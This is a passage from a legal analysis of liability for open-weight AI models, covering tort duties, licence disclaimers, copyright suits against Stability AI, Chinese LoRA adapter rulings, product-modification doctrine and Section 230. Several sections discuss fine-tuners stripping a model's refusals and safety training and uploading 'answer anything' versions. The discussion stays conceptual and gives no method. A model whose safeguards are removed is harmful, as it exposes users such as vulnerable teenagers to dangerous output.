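Developers may also have to protect weights they haven't published. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a case over a man's death in the 2001 anthrax attacks, Florida's supreme court held that a laboratory storing anthrax owed the public a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. Ramakrishnan applies this to stolen model weights. It would be strange if a company had to protect a dangerous model from thieves but owed no duty of care when releasing it to everyone.

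Tort law can discourage developers from testing their models. If the developer tests whether its model tends to encourage self-harm and finds that it does, its records may help the teenager prove causation and show that the developer knew of the risk. That knowledge can lead to punitive damages. A developer that never tests leaves less evidence, although a jury can hold the lack of testing against it. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can't solve this by themselves, and wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' work in advance.

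### Licence disclaimers

Most open models come with a licence meant to rule out all liability. DeepSeek-R1 uses the standard MIT licence, which offers the work "as is" and disclaims liability in contract, tort or otherwise. Meta's Llama licence also requires licensees to indemnify Meta (cover its costs) if a third party sues over their use of the model.

A licence is at most an agreement between the developer and whoever accepts it, so its terms do not bind an injured stranger. If a thief uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the hospital has agreed to nothing and can sue as if the disclaimer did not exist. The same is true of someone who talks to a model on a friend's laptop.

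Even people who accept such terms are not always bound by them. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a man bought a car under a contract limiting the manufacturer's responsibility to replacing defective parts. The steering failed and his wife was hurt. New Jersey's supreme court refused to enforce the limit and allowed her to recover, though she had signed nothing. Ball acknowledges that courts threw out such disclaimers for physical goods, but says the disclaimers still protect software.

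Courts are more likely to enforce waivers of negligence claims. California courts often enforce them for sports and other recreation, though not for gross negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), however, the state's supreme court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had required of a patient. An adult who accepts Meta's terms, runs Llama at home and is harmed might therefore lose an ordinary negligence claim. The teenager in Ramakrishnan's hypothetical could probably void the licence because he is a minor.

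If a business builds Llama into a product and a customer sues Meta, Meta can still use the indemnity clause to try to recover its costs from the business. But the clause doesn't stop the customer from suing Meta, and it is worth little if the licensee is bankrupt or an anonymous hobbyist.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

No court appears to have decided a claim against the developer of an open-weight model for physical injury. The main lawsuits over released weights concern copyright and trade marks, and several involve Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that people could download Stable Diffusion's weights from sites such as Hugging Face, or use the model through Stability AI's website DreamStudio and its interface for programmers.

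Copyright owners have a practical advantage over injured people. They can download the model, prompt it and show a judge the results, so they don't need a transcript from anyone's laptop.

In January 2023, the illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI and two companies that they said used its model in a federal court in California. Judge William Orrick dismissed much of the case that October but let them amend their complaint. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024), they then added Runway AI, which they said had helped train and distribute Stable Diffusion. Midpage's case summary, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), lists claims of direct and induced copyright infringement.

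Inducement means encouraging other people to infringe. Selling a tool that some buyers will misuse doesn't normally qualify. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the US Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a video recorder liable for its customers' copying, because the machine had plenty of lawful uses. But in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), it held that companies distributing file-sharing software could be liable if they had promoted it for infringement. Stability's lawyers wanted Stable Diffusion to be treated like the video recorder, as a product with plenty of lawful uses.

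In August 2024 Judge Orrick let the artists' inducement claim against Stability proceed. The artists allege that Stable Diffusion relied so heavily on copyrighted images that running it necessarily involved copies or protected elements of them. Orrick found it plausible that the model "was created to facilitate that infringement by design" (quoted in Sookman, 2024). Stability says that any such copies result from a glitch, and Orrick left that question for later.

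Stability had also argued that the artists were really alleging direct infringement. Orrick replied that whether that label was right depended on how the model works and how people other than Stability use it, as IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reports. NYU JIPEL adds that he found two theories of direct infringement plausible: that the model is itself an infringing copy, and that distributing it amounts to distributing the artists' works. Both depend on whether the works exist inside the model in some form.

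The ruling shows that publishing weights doesn't automatically end a developer's responsibility for what other people generate with them. It is of limited use to the teenager, because inducement depends on the developer's purpose, and hardly any developer wants its model to encourage self-harm. It would be more relevant to a claim against someone who advertised a model as a tool for fraud.

The trial was due to begin on 8 September 2026, but the schedule slipped again in February at Andersen's request. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies, gets pushed* (2026) then put the case last among those in line for a ruling on fair use, the main defence to copyright claims over AI training. Orrick had apparently not ruled on fair use or the merits of the inducement claim by early December.

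### Getty Images v. Stability AI

In England, the photo agency Getty Images took Stability to trial over the same model. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided the case, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), in the High Court on 4 November 2025. By then Getty had abandoned its copyright claims about outputs. It had also abandoned its claims about training, because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in the United Kingdom. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, the main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had imported or dealt in an article that it knew, or had reason to believe, was an "infringing copy".

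Smith accepted much of Getty's argument. CMS notes that she thought a model could in principle be an "article", even though it is intangible. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that she also held that offering the weights for download to people in Britain amounted to importing them, and that Stability would have had the necessary knowledge. Getty lost because she found that the weights did not contain copies of its photographs. American courts may disagree, and Orrick has yet to decide that question on evidence in *Andersen*.

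Getty is appealing, arguing that an article can be an "infringing copy" even if it never contained an actual copy. Tobitt (2025) quotes Smith's view that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026, and the court does not appear to have given judgment by early December. If Getty wins, companies that train models abroad could infringe copyright by offering the weights for download in Britain. A company that kept its model on foreign servers would not seem to be importing anything, so in this respect the law would treat open release more harshly than hosting.

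The trade mark claim is more directly relevant to who is responsible for a model's output. Stable Diffusion had sometimes produced pictures with a distorted watermark from Getty or its subsidiary iStock. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Smith rejected Stability's argument that users were responsible for what they generated. Smith seems right, since users had not chosen the training images and most would not have wanted a watermark.

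It was a narrow win, based on a few examples from older versions of the model. For the earliest versions, Smith found infringement only where people had used Stability's website or programming interface. Runway and university researchers in Munich had published the downloadable copies of those versions, so the case is weaker authority on models people run at home than the rejection of Stability's argument suggests. Trade mark liability also depends on whether a company has used a sign in the course of trade, not on whether it took reasonable care. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that Smith refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks.

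Getty is also suing Stability in the United States. In 2026 a judge dismissed only one claim, about the removal of copyright information, and allowed Getty to plead it again, according to AI Law Wiki's *Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026). Evox Productions, a car photography company, has since sued Stability, Runway and DeviantArt in California. Evox alleges that the companies trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its photographs without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

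## The Hangzhou LoRA case: responsibility for fine-tuned models

In the lawsuits over Stable Diffusion, the plaintiffs mainly blame the companies that trained and released it. In Hangzhou, China, a rights holder instead sued over an adapter that a user had added to a model to generate images of Ultraman, the giant hero of a Japanese science fiction series.

### What fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout a model, usually by small amounts, and produces a new file about as large as the old one. The model keeps most of what it had learned, but nobody can point to the part of the file that holds the new behaviour.

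Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without changing its original file. A model stores its weights in large tables called matrices. To adapt a matrix W, the fine-tuner trains two thin matrices, B and A, which are stored in a separate adapter. When the model runs, the software adds their product to the original, so the model computes with W + BA. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is eight columns wide and A is eight rows deep, the adapter needs only 65,536 numbers for that matrix, or 0.4 percent as many.

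Both methods can make a model more dangerous. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) distinguishes changes that improve a model's capabilities from changes that compromise its safety features. After either kind of change, the user is running a different model from the one the original developer tested for safety.

### The Ultraman adapter

The platform in the Hangzhou case, its name translated as Tentacle AI in Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices' *News Release* (2025), let people generate pictures and train adapters online. According to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, a user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted the settings and published the resulting LoRA. Other users could then combine it with a base model and enter a prompt to generate pictures substantially similar to the character.

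The rights holder sued the platform's operator in February 2024 and asked for RMB 300,000, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology Co*. The person who trained the adapter was not a party. The operator argued that it had only combined other people's open-source models into a neutral tool, that users had supplied all the pictures, and that China's "safe harbour" rule for online platforms therefore protected it.

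The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024. According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, it found that the operator had not infringed the copyright directly, because users had uploaded the pictures and decided what to publish. The court also found that the operator had no general duty to check uploads in advance, and that it could be liable only if it had helped users infringe and was at fault.

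The court found that it was, because the platform should have known what its users were doing. Ultraman is famous, and pictures of the character appeared on the platform's home page and on the adapters' covers. The adapter also weakened the platform's position because it produced the same character reliably. A platform usually can't predict what an image generator will draw, but here the operator could tell what people would use the adapter for and could intervene.

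The operator's terms said it would not review what users uploaded. After the rights holder sued, the operator blocked some of the material and began checking for infringement, which the court took as proof that it could have done so earlier. The operator also made money from the adapters. Hogan Lovells notes that users bought memberships and points, and that the operator rewarded them for publishing models and inviting friends. The court contrasted the operator with providers of open-source base models, who supply a general tool and are further from the profits. That suggests some leniency towards developers, but no developer was a party to the case.

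The court awarded RMB 30,000 (about $4,200), a tenth of what the rights holder had asked for, and ordered the operator to delete the infringing pictures and adapters. It refused to make the operator remove everything related to Ultraman, since people can lawfully study or enjoy the character.

The rights holder appealed, mainly to establish unfair competition as well. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the first ruling on 30 December 2024. It said that copyright law had already dealt with the conduct and that the platform's business was not designed to disrupt the market. It also gave the operator credit for the measures it took after being sued. The lower court had used those same measures to show that the operator could have acted earlier.

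### When the fine-tuner is the defendant

A court in Shanghai considered the fine-tuner's own liability on 3 November 2025. A user, Li, had trained and published an adapter for generating images of Medusa, a character from a Chinese animated series. HLC's *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* reports that the court held Li liable for copying the character while training the adapter and for distributing the results. The platform was not held liable because it had a complaints system, removed the adapters promptly, improved its screening and forwarded the rights holder's notices.

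It is less clear when training on someone else's pictures is itself unlawful. CMS considers the Hangzhou judgment the first in China to treat AI training as fair use, but Hogan Lovells reports only that the court thought the defence could apply in theory. Li's adapter existed to reproduce one character, which makes the case for fair use very weak.

A platform can also be liable for pictures its own system generates. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered another operator to pay RMB 10,000 over Ultraman pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intellectual Property 2026* that the court treated this as direct infringement because the system itself had generated the pictures in response to prompts.

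### From copied pictures to injured people

The Hangzhou court's questions about the platform would also matter in an American negligence case, where a jury would consider what danger the defendant should have seen and what it could reasonably have done about it. A defendant that profited would find it harder to argue that checking the most popular adapters would have cost too much, though negligence does not require profit.

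Danger is usually harder to see than infringement, though. Anyone could recognise Ultraman on an adapter's cover, but an adapter that makes a companion chatbot more affectionate doesn't look harmful, even if it also makes the model worse at responding to suicidal users. The comparison works better when the uploader advertises the danger, for example by promising a model that will help with fraud.

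Proof is harder too, because an injured person has to show that the adapter changed the model's replies and that the changed replies caused the injury. An American plaintiff also could not use the platform's later precautions as freely as the rights holder did. Federal courts don't admit such precautions to prove negligence, because doing so might discourage defendants from taking them. Courts may admit them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it.

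In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on a case closer to the problem of injury. A Mr Liang had asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. It then said he would receive RMB 100,000 if it was wrong. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court rejected his claim for RMB 9,999. It held that the chatbot was a service, so he had to prove fault, and that the company had taken reasonable care.

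The court reasoned in part that generative AI lacks the stable, inspectable quality of a product. That describes a hosted chatbot better than a downloaded adapter, which stays the same and which anyone can test. The court also said that providers must meet higher standards in healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship. Liang had suffered no actual harm, so the case leaves open how courts would treat a claim from someone who had.

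### Substantial modification in American law

American courts have long dealt with products that someone altered after the sale, mostly factory and farm machines. The leading New York case concerns Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who operated a plastic-moulding machine. His employer had cut a hole in the machine's safety gate, and his hand went through it. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, Chief Judge Cooke (1980) held that a manufacturer is not liable, in negligence or strict liability, when a later modification substantially alters the product and is the proximate cause of the injury.

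New York applies this rule strictly. A later decision, published on the website Syfert, quotes *Robinson* as protecting the manufacturer when someone disables a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". But *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc* mentions an exception for products purposely made to permit or encourage use without the safety feature.

The rule also does not apply when the safety feature was defective. In *Hoover v. New Holland* (2014), a post-hole digger dragged Jessica Bowers into its driveline. Judge Abdus-Salaam, writing for New York's highest court, explained that the owner had removed a plastic safety shield after years of use damaged it beyond repair. The companies that sold the digger blamed the owner. But they were not entitled to win without a trial, because there was evidence that the shield was defective and that the defect had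 led to its removal, according to New York Appellate Digest's *A Third-Party's Removal of a Safety Device Did Not Require Summary Judgment*.

Even if a modification defeats the design claim, the maker may still be liable for failing to warn. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a worker lost his hand and forearm in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. The grinder carried no warning against using it without one. New York's highest court held that the modification did not necessarily bar a claim over the missing warning, partly because adding a warning is much easier than designing a machine nobody can alter. Pfotenhauer, in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, reports that the jury divided liability between the employer (95 percent) and Hobart, the manufacturer (5 percent), and assigned a third of the total responsibility to the worker. When the case returned to a federal appeals court,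 Judge Guido Calabresi noted that a warning could have told the worker that guards for such grinders existed, which he might not have known.

Other states are less protective of manufacturers. California's standard jury instruction treats modification like misuse, so a change the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen is not a complete defence. On Robinson's facts, a manufacturer would have found it much harder to avoid liability in California.

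### Three fine-tuners

Suppose a company trains Qwen on kidney specialists' notes and sells the result to clinics, and the model recommends a dangerous dose. If the notes contained the error, the company introduced the defect, and Alibaba has a good defence almost anywhere. If the original Qwen recommends the same dose, the modification did not cause the injury, and Alibaba cannot rely on *Robinson*. The case is harder if the original Qwen was already somewhat unreliable about doses, which matters little in a general assistant but a great deal in a clinic. Most of the responsibility should fall on the company, because it chose the medical use and could have paid doctors to test the model before selling it.

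Another fine-tuner, a hobbyist, trains a model on romantic dialogue to make a warmer companion and posts it online. The new version no longer directs suicidal users to help, a change the hobbyist neither intended nor noticed. A court would ask whether a reasonable person would have rerun some safety tests before sharing the model. A company could hardly argue that the tests were unnecessary, but a jury might be more forgiving of an amateur who followed a popular tutorial, at least until warnings about this problem become common.

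Under *Hoover*, the injured user's lawyers have a promising argument against the developer. Developers publish weights partly so that people can fine-tune them, and if ordinary fine-tuning wears away the safety training, that training resembles a shield that breaks in normal use. The developer can reply that nobody knows how to make safety training that survives every later change. This is a decent answer to the design claim but a poor one to a claim over warnings, since telling fine-tuners to test the model again would take almost no effort.

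Suppose, finally, that someone strips out a model's refusals and uploads it with a note promising that it will answer anything. Some people have good reasons to want such a model, including novelists who write about murder and security researchers who study attacks. But the uploader has removed protection from everyone who downloads the file, including teenagers, and will struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. In New York, *Robinson* would probably protect the original developer from a design claim, and a warning would not have stopped someone who wanted the safeguards gone. The plaintiff might invoke the exception for products made for use without their safety features, since open weights permit every kind of change. That argument seems weak if the developer trained the model to refuse and told people to keep the refusals in place.

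### Should developers answer for removal they could foresee?

The first argument for holding developers partly responsible is that they know people strip the safeguards from popular open models. In *Robinson*, the employer altered one machine, but a single fine-tuner can alter a model once and supply it to thousands of strangers. The original safeguard may therefore protect far fewer people than a gate on a factory machine. Developers also choose which safeguards to use, and some are harder to remove than others. For example, leaving certain material out of the training data limits what a model can produce more than only training it to refuse requests for that material.

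In a pending California case, three Tennessee teenagers say that someone they knew used an app to turn their photographs into child sexual abuse material. In July 2026 they added Stability AI as a defendant, alleging that the app relied on its image models, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Stability had filtered sexual content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and users complained of censorship. Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms representing the plaintiffs, says the company then dropped the stronger restrictions from its next release to win users back. Stability calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong". No judge appears to have ruled on the claims against Stability.

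The plaintiffs object to Stability's own decision to relax its restrictions, so they don't have to hold it responsible for somebody else removing a safeguard. They will still have to address the app maker's role and the perpetrator's crime.

On the other side, *Robinson* reflects a sensible worry that manufacturers can't make products impossible to abuse. If developers had to pay whenever someone deliberately undid their precautions, they would be insuring the conduct of people they had tried to stop. They might then remove useful medical or security knowledge from their models, or not release weights. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that fine-tuning can also weaken closed models when their owners let customers train them, though those owners can at least watch for it.

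A developer shouldn't be liable merely because it could foresee that people would remove a model's safeguards. But it shouldn't count on those safeguards when deciding whether to publish the model if it expects people to remove them. Their removal is no good reason to blame the developer if the model would be reasonably safe to release without them; otherwise, the release was careless before anyone altered the file. New York may not allow even a claim for careless release, because *Robinson* covers negligence as well as strict liability. A plaintiff there would have to persuade the court that the case concerns the decision to publish the model and not its design.

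### Rules for fine-tuners, and how to find them

Lawsuits come after an injury, so Williams and colleagues consider what governments could do beforehand, mainly in the European Union and Britain. Governments could regulate fine-tuners directly, for example by requiring some of them to test altered models for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. They could instead require the original developers to guard against risky modifications. Or they could leave regulation as it is, clarify how tort law applies and issue voluntary guidance.

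Williams and colleagues favour starting with guidance and including modification risks in any rules for original developers. They would regulate fine-tuners directly only where fine-tuners could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This caution makes sense because there are many fine-tuners, and some know little about the models they alter. But their suggestion that developers restrict certain modifications works much better for hosted models than for published weights, where the developer can rely on little beyond its licence. European law may not cover the fine-tuner either. Gomes notes that removing safeguards takes too little computing power to count as a significant modification under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI.

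Clearer tort law would influence the kidney company, which has a name, customers and probably insurance, more than an uploader known only by a username. An American plaintiff can sue such a person as "John Doe" and ask the court to order the model hub to hand over the account's email address and connection records. If the uploader claims a right to speak anonymously, the plaintiff may first have to show evidence supporting the claim, as a New Jersey appeals court required in *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a case about anonymous posts on a message board. It isn't clear whether courts would treat uploading weights the same way.

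The records may lead only to a disposable email address, or to a student abroad with no money. The injured person may also have to find several people. One may have removed the safeguards, a second combined the result with someone else's adapter, and a third compressed it and uploaded it under a new name. Yet the injured person may know only the name of the last file. In Shanghai the rights holder could at least sue Li, who had trained and published the adapter through an account on the platform. A fine-tuner who trains at home does not need an account until uploading the result.

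## Section 230 and similar immunities applied to models, hubs and runners

If nobody can trace the person who uploaded a dangerous model, the hub that distributed it is an obvious company to sue. In an American court, the hub's first defence would probably be Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content. Chatbot operators, open-weight developers and makers of local runners might also try this defence, but they are less likely to succeed.

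### The statute and its test

Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York trial court held that an early online service could be liable for a defamatory post, as a newspaper would be, because it had tried to moderate its message boards. The ruling penalized services for trying to moderate. Section 230's main provision, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider".

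Courts usually set three requirements for Section 230 immunity. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from someone else. The statute doesn't affect federal criminal law or intellectual property claims, so it didn't protect Stability AI against the artists and photographers who sued it.

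An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. Read literally, this would strip protection from a website that corrected a user's spelling. Many courts therefore ask whether the defendant materially contributed to whatever made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the test with Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site. It was not immune for a search system that filtered listings by sex, sexual orientation and whether people had children, but was immune for what users typed into a blank box about the roommate they wanted. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a website lost protection because it had paid researchers to obtain confidential phone records. Google kept its protection in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), although its automatic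 search snippets wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in a child indecency case.

### Claims about design

Plaintiffs often get around Section 230 by arguing that they aren't suing over publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men died in a high-speed crash after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Their parents said the filter encouraged speeding. A federal appeals court let them sue because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product was separate from editing or removing users' messages.

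Massachusetts's highest court followed similar reasoning in April 2026, when it allowed the state to sue Meta over Instagram features that allegedly encourage compulsive use by children (Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*). Eric Goldman, a law professor and prominent defender of Section 230, thinks such rulings leave little of the statute (*With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*).

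Courts disagree most about recommendation algorithms. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) contrasts two appeals court rulings. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal court allowed claims that TikTok's feed had steered harmful videos to a child. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York court held that Section 230 protects such algorithms. The disagreement matters less for chatbots, because they write new text as well as choosing what to show.

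### The operator of a hosted chatbot

OpenAI clearly provides an interactive computer service, since millions of people use its servers. Whether ChatGPT's words come from "another information content provider" is contested.

The best argument that Section 230 covers language model output is that ChatGPT produces nothing without a prompt and draws on text other people wrote. Two federal trial courts have protected search engines from claims over automatically suggested search terms, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a language model also works by predicting likely next words. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, describe a spectrum between a search engine and a creative engine. A system that only quotes web pages would have a good claim to immunity, while one that composes its own sentences probably would not. They also point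 out an awkward incentive, because paying contractors to write example answers is the safer way to train but makes a company look more like the author of the output than relying on user ratings does.

The argument against immunity fits the statute better. OpenAI chose the training data, trained the model and wrote its instructions, so it is hard to see how it could avoid being responsible at least "in part". SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230 with former congressman Chris Cox, as saying that the law should not protect AI companies over content they generate. Reason reports that Cox agrees. Courts don't have to follow what legislators say decades later, but few judges will ignore it.

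The closest court ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram, and alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had produced some of the ads' text and images. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, who is also hearing the *Lyons* case against OpenAI, refused to dismiss the claims under Section 230. The scammers had supplied the idea, but the wording was "still the creation of Meta".

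On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, Seeborg held that Section 230 did protect Meta where the plaintiffs complained only that its algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. In June, though, Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case because, if Meta had helped to write the false statements, a federal securities statute barred the investors from suing over them under state law.

Some chatbot companies have chosen not to plead the immunity. Character Technologies did not rely on it in *Garcia*, which an expert told Fortune (2025) was a kind of admission that the defence is probably invalid. OpenAI didn't use it either when the radio host Mark Walters sued over ChatGPT's false claim that he was involved in embezzlement. It won in 2025 on ordinary defamation law, partly because it warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, Tran (2026) explains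 the choice as tactical, since a company that can win another way has no reason to risk a bad precedent. This seems right for *Walters*, but it doesn't explain why Character Technologies didn't use a defence that might have ended a much more dangerous case.

In 2026 the Daily Journal reported that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI output. That still appears to be true as of early December.

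### The developer of an open-weight model

When Alibaba uploads Qwen to Hugging Face, it is at least a "user" of an interactive computer service, and Section 230 protects users as well as providers. But the immunity covers only information provided by someone else, and Alibaba made the file. If the file is the relevant information, the immunity does not apply.

Alibaba would have to argue that the relevant information is the harmful reply, and that whoever wrote the prompt or fine-tuned the model provided it. This argument is slightly stronger for Alibaba than for OpenAI, since Alibaba neither ran the model nor wrote the system prompt. But the statute defines a content provider by reference to information provided "through the Internet or any other interactive computer service", and a reply generated offline passes through neither. In any case, the most likely claim is that Alibaba did not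 test the model enough before releasing it. That claim concerns Alibaba's own conduct, as the claim about the speed filter concerned Snap's.

People who pass on someone else's model are better protected. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's supreme court held that Section 230 protected a woman who had reposted another person's allegedly defamatory article online. Someone who uploads an unaltered copy of Qwen is in much the same position. Someone who compresses the model first has changed it, and a court would presumably ask whether the compression contributed to the harm. A fine-tuner who deliberately removed the model's refusals could hardly deny contributing to the harm.

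### A hub that hosts the model

A hub has the strongest claim to immunity of the four, because it runs servers that many people use and someone else uploads the models. Henderson and colleagues think the host of a third party's model is probably immune even if the model's creator isn't. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants to deny immunity to AI companies, but in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026) he accepts that it may still cover hosting content that users made with AI.

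A plaintiff could argue that model weights are not "information" under Section 230, because people run them and don't read them. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon when a replacement laptop battery sold by another company exploded, because the claim concerned Amazon's part in the sale. But a battery isn't information, and Amazon had stored it, taken the payment and shipped it. A hub that gives away files is more like an app store. In September 2026 a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred a proposed class action over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's Play Store and dismissed it, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). People run apps too, so the hub seems likely to win this point. Judge Conway's view that an app can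 be a product doesn't settle the question, since software could be both a product and information.

A hub's defense also depends on whether the claim is about the model file or its output. If the plaintiff says the hub should have refused or removed the model, the claim treats the hub as a publisher, because publishers decide what to carry. If the plaintiff blames the hub for text the model generated on somebody's laptop, the hub can argue that it never published that text.

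The plaintiff therefore needs to point to something the hub did itself. Paying people to make adapters that produce sexual images of real women would look a lot like *Accusearch*. A hub can also be compared to EZ Lynk, which Eric Goldman's blog post *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) describes as a type of app store. Drivers used EZ Lynk to install software files called tunes, written by other companies, and the American government sued because some tunes disabled emissions controls. A federal appeals court revived the suit in August 2025 because the government had alleged that EZ Lynk worked with the people who wrote the tunes.

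Safety promises are a less certain basis for a claim. The Massachusetts court let the state argue that Meta had misled the public about Instagram's safety, but the Play Store plaintiffs lost even though they had also accused Google of falsely advertising its store as safe. A hub that runs models on its own servers is in a weaker position too, because its computers generate each reply. It could try to distinguish *Bouck* by arguing that someone else had built the model.

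Even a hub with a good defence may have to pay for a long lawsuit. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that this makes it harder for services of all sizes to end such suits early. A small site that hosts adapters as a hobby might have to settle because, unlike Meta, it can't afford to wait.

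### A runner that works offline

It is unclear whether Section 230 applies to LM Studio or llama.cpp. The statute covers an "access software provider", including a maker of client software that analyses or displays content, which could describe a local runner. But the provider must also provide or enable "computer access by multiple users to a computer server", and a program that reads a file from one person's disk doesn't obviously do that.

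Henderson and colleagues doubted that the definition covers offline models, but noted that a small design change could bring them within it, such as having the program check the time with an online server. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court held that the maker of an antivirus program qualified because customers' copies fetched updates from its servers. Ollama downloads models from its maker's servers, so it could make a similar argument. Still, it would be strange if a company's immunity for a reply generated offline depended on an earlier download. Ollama also starts a server on the user's machine so that other programs can send it requests, but usually only one person uses that server.

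If a runner did qualify for Section 230 immunity, its maker could argue more convincingly than OpenAI that the output came from someone else, since it neither trained the model nor wrote the prompt. But a plaintiff would probably complain about the runner's own defaults or missing warnings, and Section 230 tends not to bar such design claims.

### Two German rulings

In 2026, German courts considered to whom a chatbot's statements should be attributed. Aesthetify, a cosmetic surgery business run by doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, had a website chatbot that described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They hold no such specialist qualification. After a consumer association complained, the company switched the chatbot off and corrected it. According to the law firm Härting, the company admitted that the statements were wrong but refused to give a formal undertaking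 not to repeat them.

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered Aesthetify to stop making the false statements (Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*). The company had argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, and compares the case to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The Hamm ruling was not yet final in June. It was an injunction under unfair competition law, so the court did not award damages to a patient or consider physical injury.

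Later that month, a regional court in Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers that had appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to the blog Techdirt, the summaries had linked the publishers to scams, and the court considered the summaries Google's own content because these connections appeared in none of the linked sources. DPA's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) notes that Google could appeal.

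A clinic that ran Qwen on its own server would presumably be as responsible to its patients as Aesthetify was, even though Alibaba trained the model. The reasoning doesn't extend as easily to Alibaba, because it would not have presented the answers as its own.

### Protection that ends with notice

A hub in Europe has weaker protection than an American one. Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material stored by a user if the host doesn't know about it. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it finds out, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access. Hosts must give people a way to report illegal content, and a sufficiently precise report counts as knowledge if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Hosts have no general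 duty to monitor what users upload.

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act sets a similar rule for copyright. A qualifying host doesn't have to pay damages for infringing material that users store, but it must remove the material promptly after a valid notice and have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. It loses the protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. If the uploader disputes the notice, the host restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. In the Hangzhou case, the platform lost its protection under a comparable Chinese rule because it should have known about the Ultraman adapters.

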